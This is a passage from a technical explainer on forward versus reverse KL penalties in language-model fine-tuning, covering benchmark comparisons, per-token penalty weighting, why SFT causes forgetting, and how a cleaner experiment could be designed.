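| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Reverse KL did better on five of the six. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model more random than is useful for mathematics. A forward penalty discourages the model from dropping anything the reference model does, including its mistakes. If the reference model is wrong 60 percent of the time, reducing this to 1 percent incurs a forward penalty of 2.09 and a reverse penalty of 0.86. Removing the remaining errors makes the forward penalty infinite, while the reverse penalty stays below 0.92. So forward KL can be better for teaching a model new answers but worse for restraining it.

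Reverse KL's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. It averaged 52.4 percent over the six benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for forward KL. When the researchers repeated both runs after subtracting an estimated average from the penalty, reverse KL scored 47.9 and forward KL 46.4. The adjustment lowered reverse KL's average by 4.5 points, about as much as the original gap between the two directions, and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8 to 68.3 percent. Subtracting an average that doesn't depend on the model's choices should affect only the noise in training. This one depends on the length of each answer, so it may have changed the objective too. *The Choice of Divergence*, discussed earlier, favoured forward penalties.

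A forward KL penalty is also difficult to estimate from the trained model's own answers. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 5 percent of the time and the trained model gives it only 0.01 percent of the time. That answer should add 0.31 to the forward KL, but it has only a 1.3 percent chance of appearing in 128 samples. When it does appear, it enters the estimate with a value of about 3,100. The estimated penalty therefore usually misses the omissions it is meant to prevent, and occasionally produces a very large correction. An experiment that estimates forward KL this way tests the effect of the estimator as well as the direction of the KL.

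The main subject of Yao and colleagues is how training should apply the penalty to individual tokens. Many programs penalise each token only for its own departure from the reference model. But an early token also determines which prefixes come later, so it shares responsibility for the departures that follow. For reverse KL, the correct weight for token t is

advantage − β × Σ log(π/π_ref), summed over token t and all later tokens

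where the advantage measures how far the answer's reward lies above the average for the prompt. If an opening word departs from the reference model by 0.1 and leads to text that departs by another 2, the usual method charges the word for 0.1 and this one charges it for 2.1.

With a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, the new weights raised the average over the six benchmarks from 61.8 to 72.6 percent. With 4 billion parameters, the average fell from 68.3 to 66.6 percent. Both versions penalise reverse KL to the same reference model, so results from studies that nominally use the same divergence can still differ by ten points.

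### Why SFT can forget more than reinforcement learning

Researchers have reported that SFT makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does, even though forward KL is mode-covering and might be expected to preserve old abilities. Lambert's textbook explains that SFT minimises the forward KL from the new demonstrations, so it protects the behaviours in the new dataset and not those of the old model. Protecting the old model's behaviours would require a different term, KL(π_ref‖π), measured on prompts that represent its old abilities.

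Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in style A 30 percent of the time, in style B 10 percent and in style C 0.1 percent, and is otherwise wrong. All the new demonstrations are correct and in style C. The SFT loss is lowest when the model always answers correctly in style C, which puts it 6.9 nats from its starting point, measured by KL(π‖π_ref). Reward training with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers keeps the original proportions among the three styles and moves the model only 0.9 nats. Both models always answer these questions correctly, but a larger change to parameters that serve many tasks gives more opportunity to damage performance on the other tasks.

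Zhu and colleagues measured part of this effect. They looked at positions in about 200 tool-use training examples where the teacher's prediction of the demonstrated token was uncertain. Before training, the model gave that token a probability of 10 percent on average, and its five most probable tokens had 88 percent in total. After SFT, the demonstrated token had 94 percent and those five tokens had 5 percent, so the model covered the demonstrations almost perfectly but lost most of what it used to write at those positions.

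They also measured forgetting directly, with five general tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the new task, then the average number of points lost across the five tests. All three methods use forward KL.

| Model and new task | SFT | Self-distillation on demonstrated answers | SDFT (student's own answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
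| Qwen2.5-3B, tools | 60.8% / 4.7 | 66.3% / 4.7 | 55.7% / 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, tools | 62.9% / 5.0 | 71.1% / 4.3 | 60.8% / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools | 66.0% / 2.0 | 67.0% / 1.2 | 35.1% / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 62.9% / 2.8 | 65.0% / 2.4 | 63.9% / 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news | 36.8% / 7.0 | 38.0% / 6.5 | 10.3% / 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, news | 35.5% / 7.3 | 38.8% / 7.7 | 7.8% / 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 48.3% / 5.5 | 45.8% / 4.1 | 5.8% / 0.8 |

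Training on the student's own answers caused the least forgetting in six of the seven cases, so a model can retain more without reverse KL. However, models trained this way also learned less than with SFT in six of the seven. A model that learned nothing would keep its old abilities too, and Llama on tool use was close to this case. It kept all its old abilities but ended up worse at using tools than before training.

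The comparison is fairest when both methods learned about equally well. With Qwen3-4B on tool use, SDFT finished two points behind SFT but lost only 1.6 points on the old tests, compared with SFT's 5.0. With Qwen3-8B, SDFT finished one point ahead but lost 4.5 points, compared with SFT's 2.8. That loss came from IFEval, which tests instruction following, where SDFT's score fell from 40.8 to 17.1 percent. On the other four tests, it lost nothing on average. These two cases suggest that using the student's own answers improves retention, but they are too few to establish it.

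None of the methods in this study used a reward, so the study doesn't directly compare SFT with reinforcement learning. It also reports no retention scores for reverse KL. Its results therefore separate the source of the text from the direction of KL only by showing that training on the student's own answers can coincide with less forgetting when the divergence is forward.

A developer can add the missing protection to SFT by penalising λ × KL(π_ref‖π). Along the demonstrated answers, the combined loss is, apart from a constant,

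−Σ [p(y) + λ π_ref(y)] log π(y)

By Gibbs' inequality, the minimum is at

π(y) = [p(y) + λ π_ref(y)] / (1 + λ)

The target is a mixture of the demonstrators and the old model. If the old model assigns a new fact zero probability, the target assigns it 91 percent at λ = 0.1 and only 50 percent at λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues tested this penalty on the news questions. At λ = 0.1 the model learned about as well as with SFT, but from 0.3 upwards it learned much less. They didn't report how much it forgot.

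### Which parameters change

How much a model forgets also depends on which of its parameters training can change. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which normally reasons step by step before answering, on 300,000 science questions paired only with final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model steadily further from its original behaviour. Its average score on reasoning tests fell at first and never rose much above its starting level.

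The researchers then kept the data, the loss and the optimiser the same, but updated only some of the layers, such as a few at the bottom and a few at the top. Several of these choices improved the model on the target task and preserved its reasoning and general abilities. The same was true for a 14-billion-parameter model and for translation. So when one training method causes more forgetting than another, the objective isn't necessarily the reason.

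Their analysis starts from how KL behaves near the reference model. For a small parameter change Δ,

KL(π_ref‖π) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each parameter. Yuan and colleagues fix this quantity as a budget and look for the change that improves the target task most within it.

Reverse KL has the same approximation, so the direction of a penalty hardly matters while the model stays close to its reference. If the reference model splits its answers 50/50 and the trained model moves to 60/40, forward KL is 0.0204 and reverse KL is 0.0201. If it moves to 99/1, they are 1.61 and 0.64. Comparisons with strong penalties or short training may show no difference between the directions because the models haven't moved far enough from the reference.

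### What a clean test would need

Zhu and colleagues cover three of the four combinations of KL direction and text source. A clean test would add reverse KL on the student's own answers, use the same teacher throughout, and compute both divergences from the full next-token distributions to remove sampling noise. It would also update the same layers in every condition, tune the learning rate for each, and repeat each run several times.

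Learning less usually means forgetting less, so the researchers would save the model at many points during training and compare old abilities at equal accuracy on the new task. They would need at least two kinds of task, one that the model already gets right in perhaps a tenth of its attempts and one that it almost never gets right. Adding reward training on the same questions would connect the results to the reports about forgetting.

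If KL direction affects only the speed of learning, the forward and reverse models should reach the same accuracy and retention with enough training. If forgetting depends on the source of the training text, both models should retain more at the same accuracy when trained on their own answers than when trained on demonstrated ones. If reverse KL itself protects old abilities, it should also do so when the model is trained on demonstrated answers.
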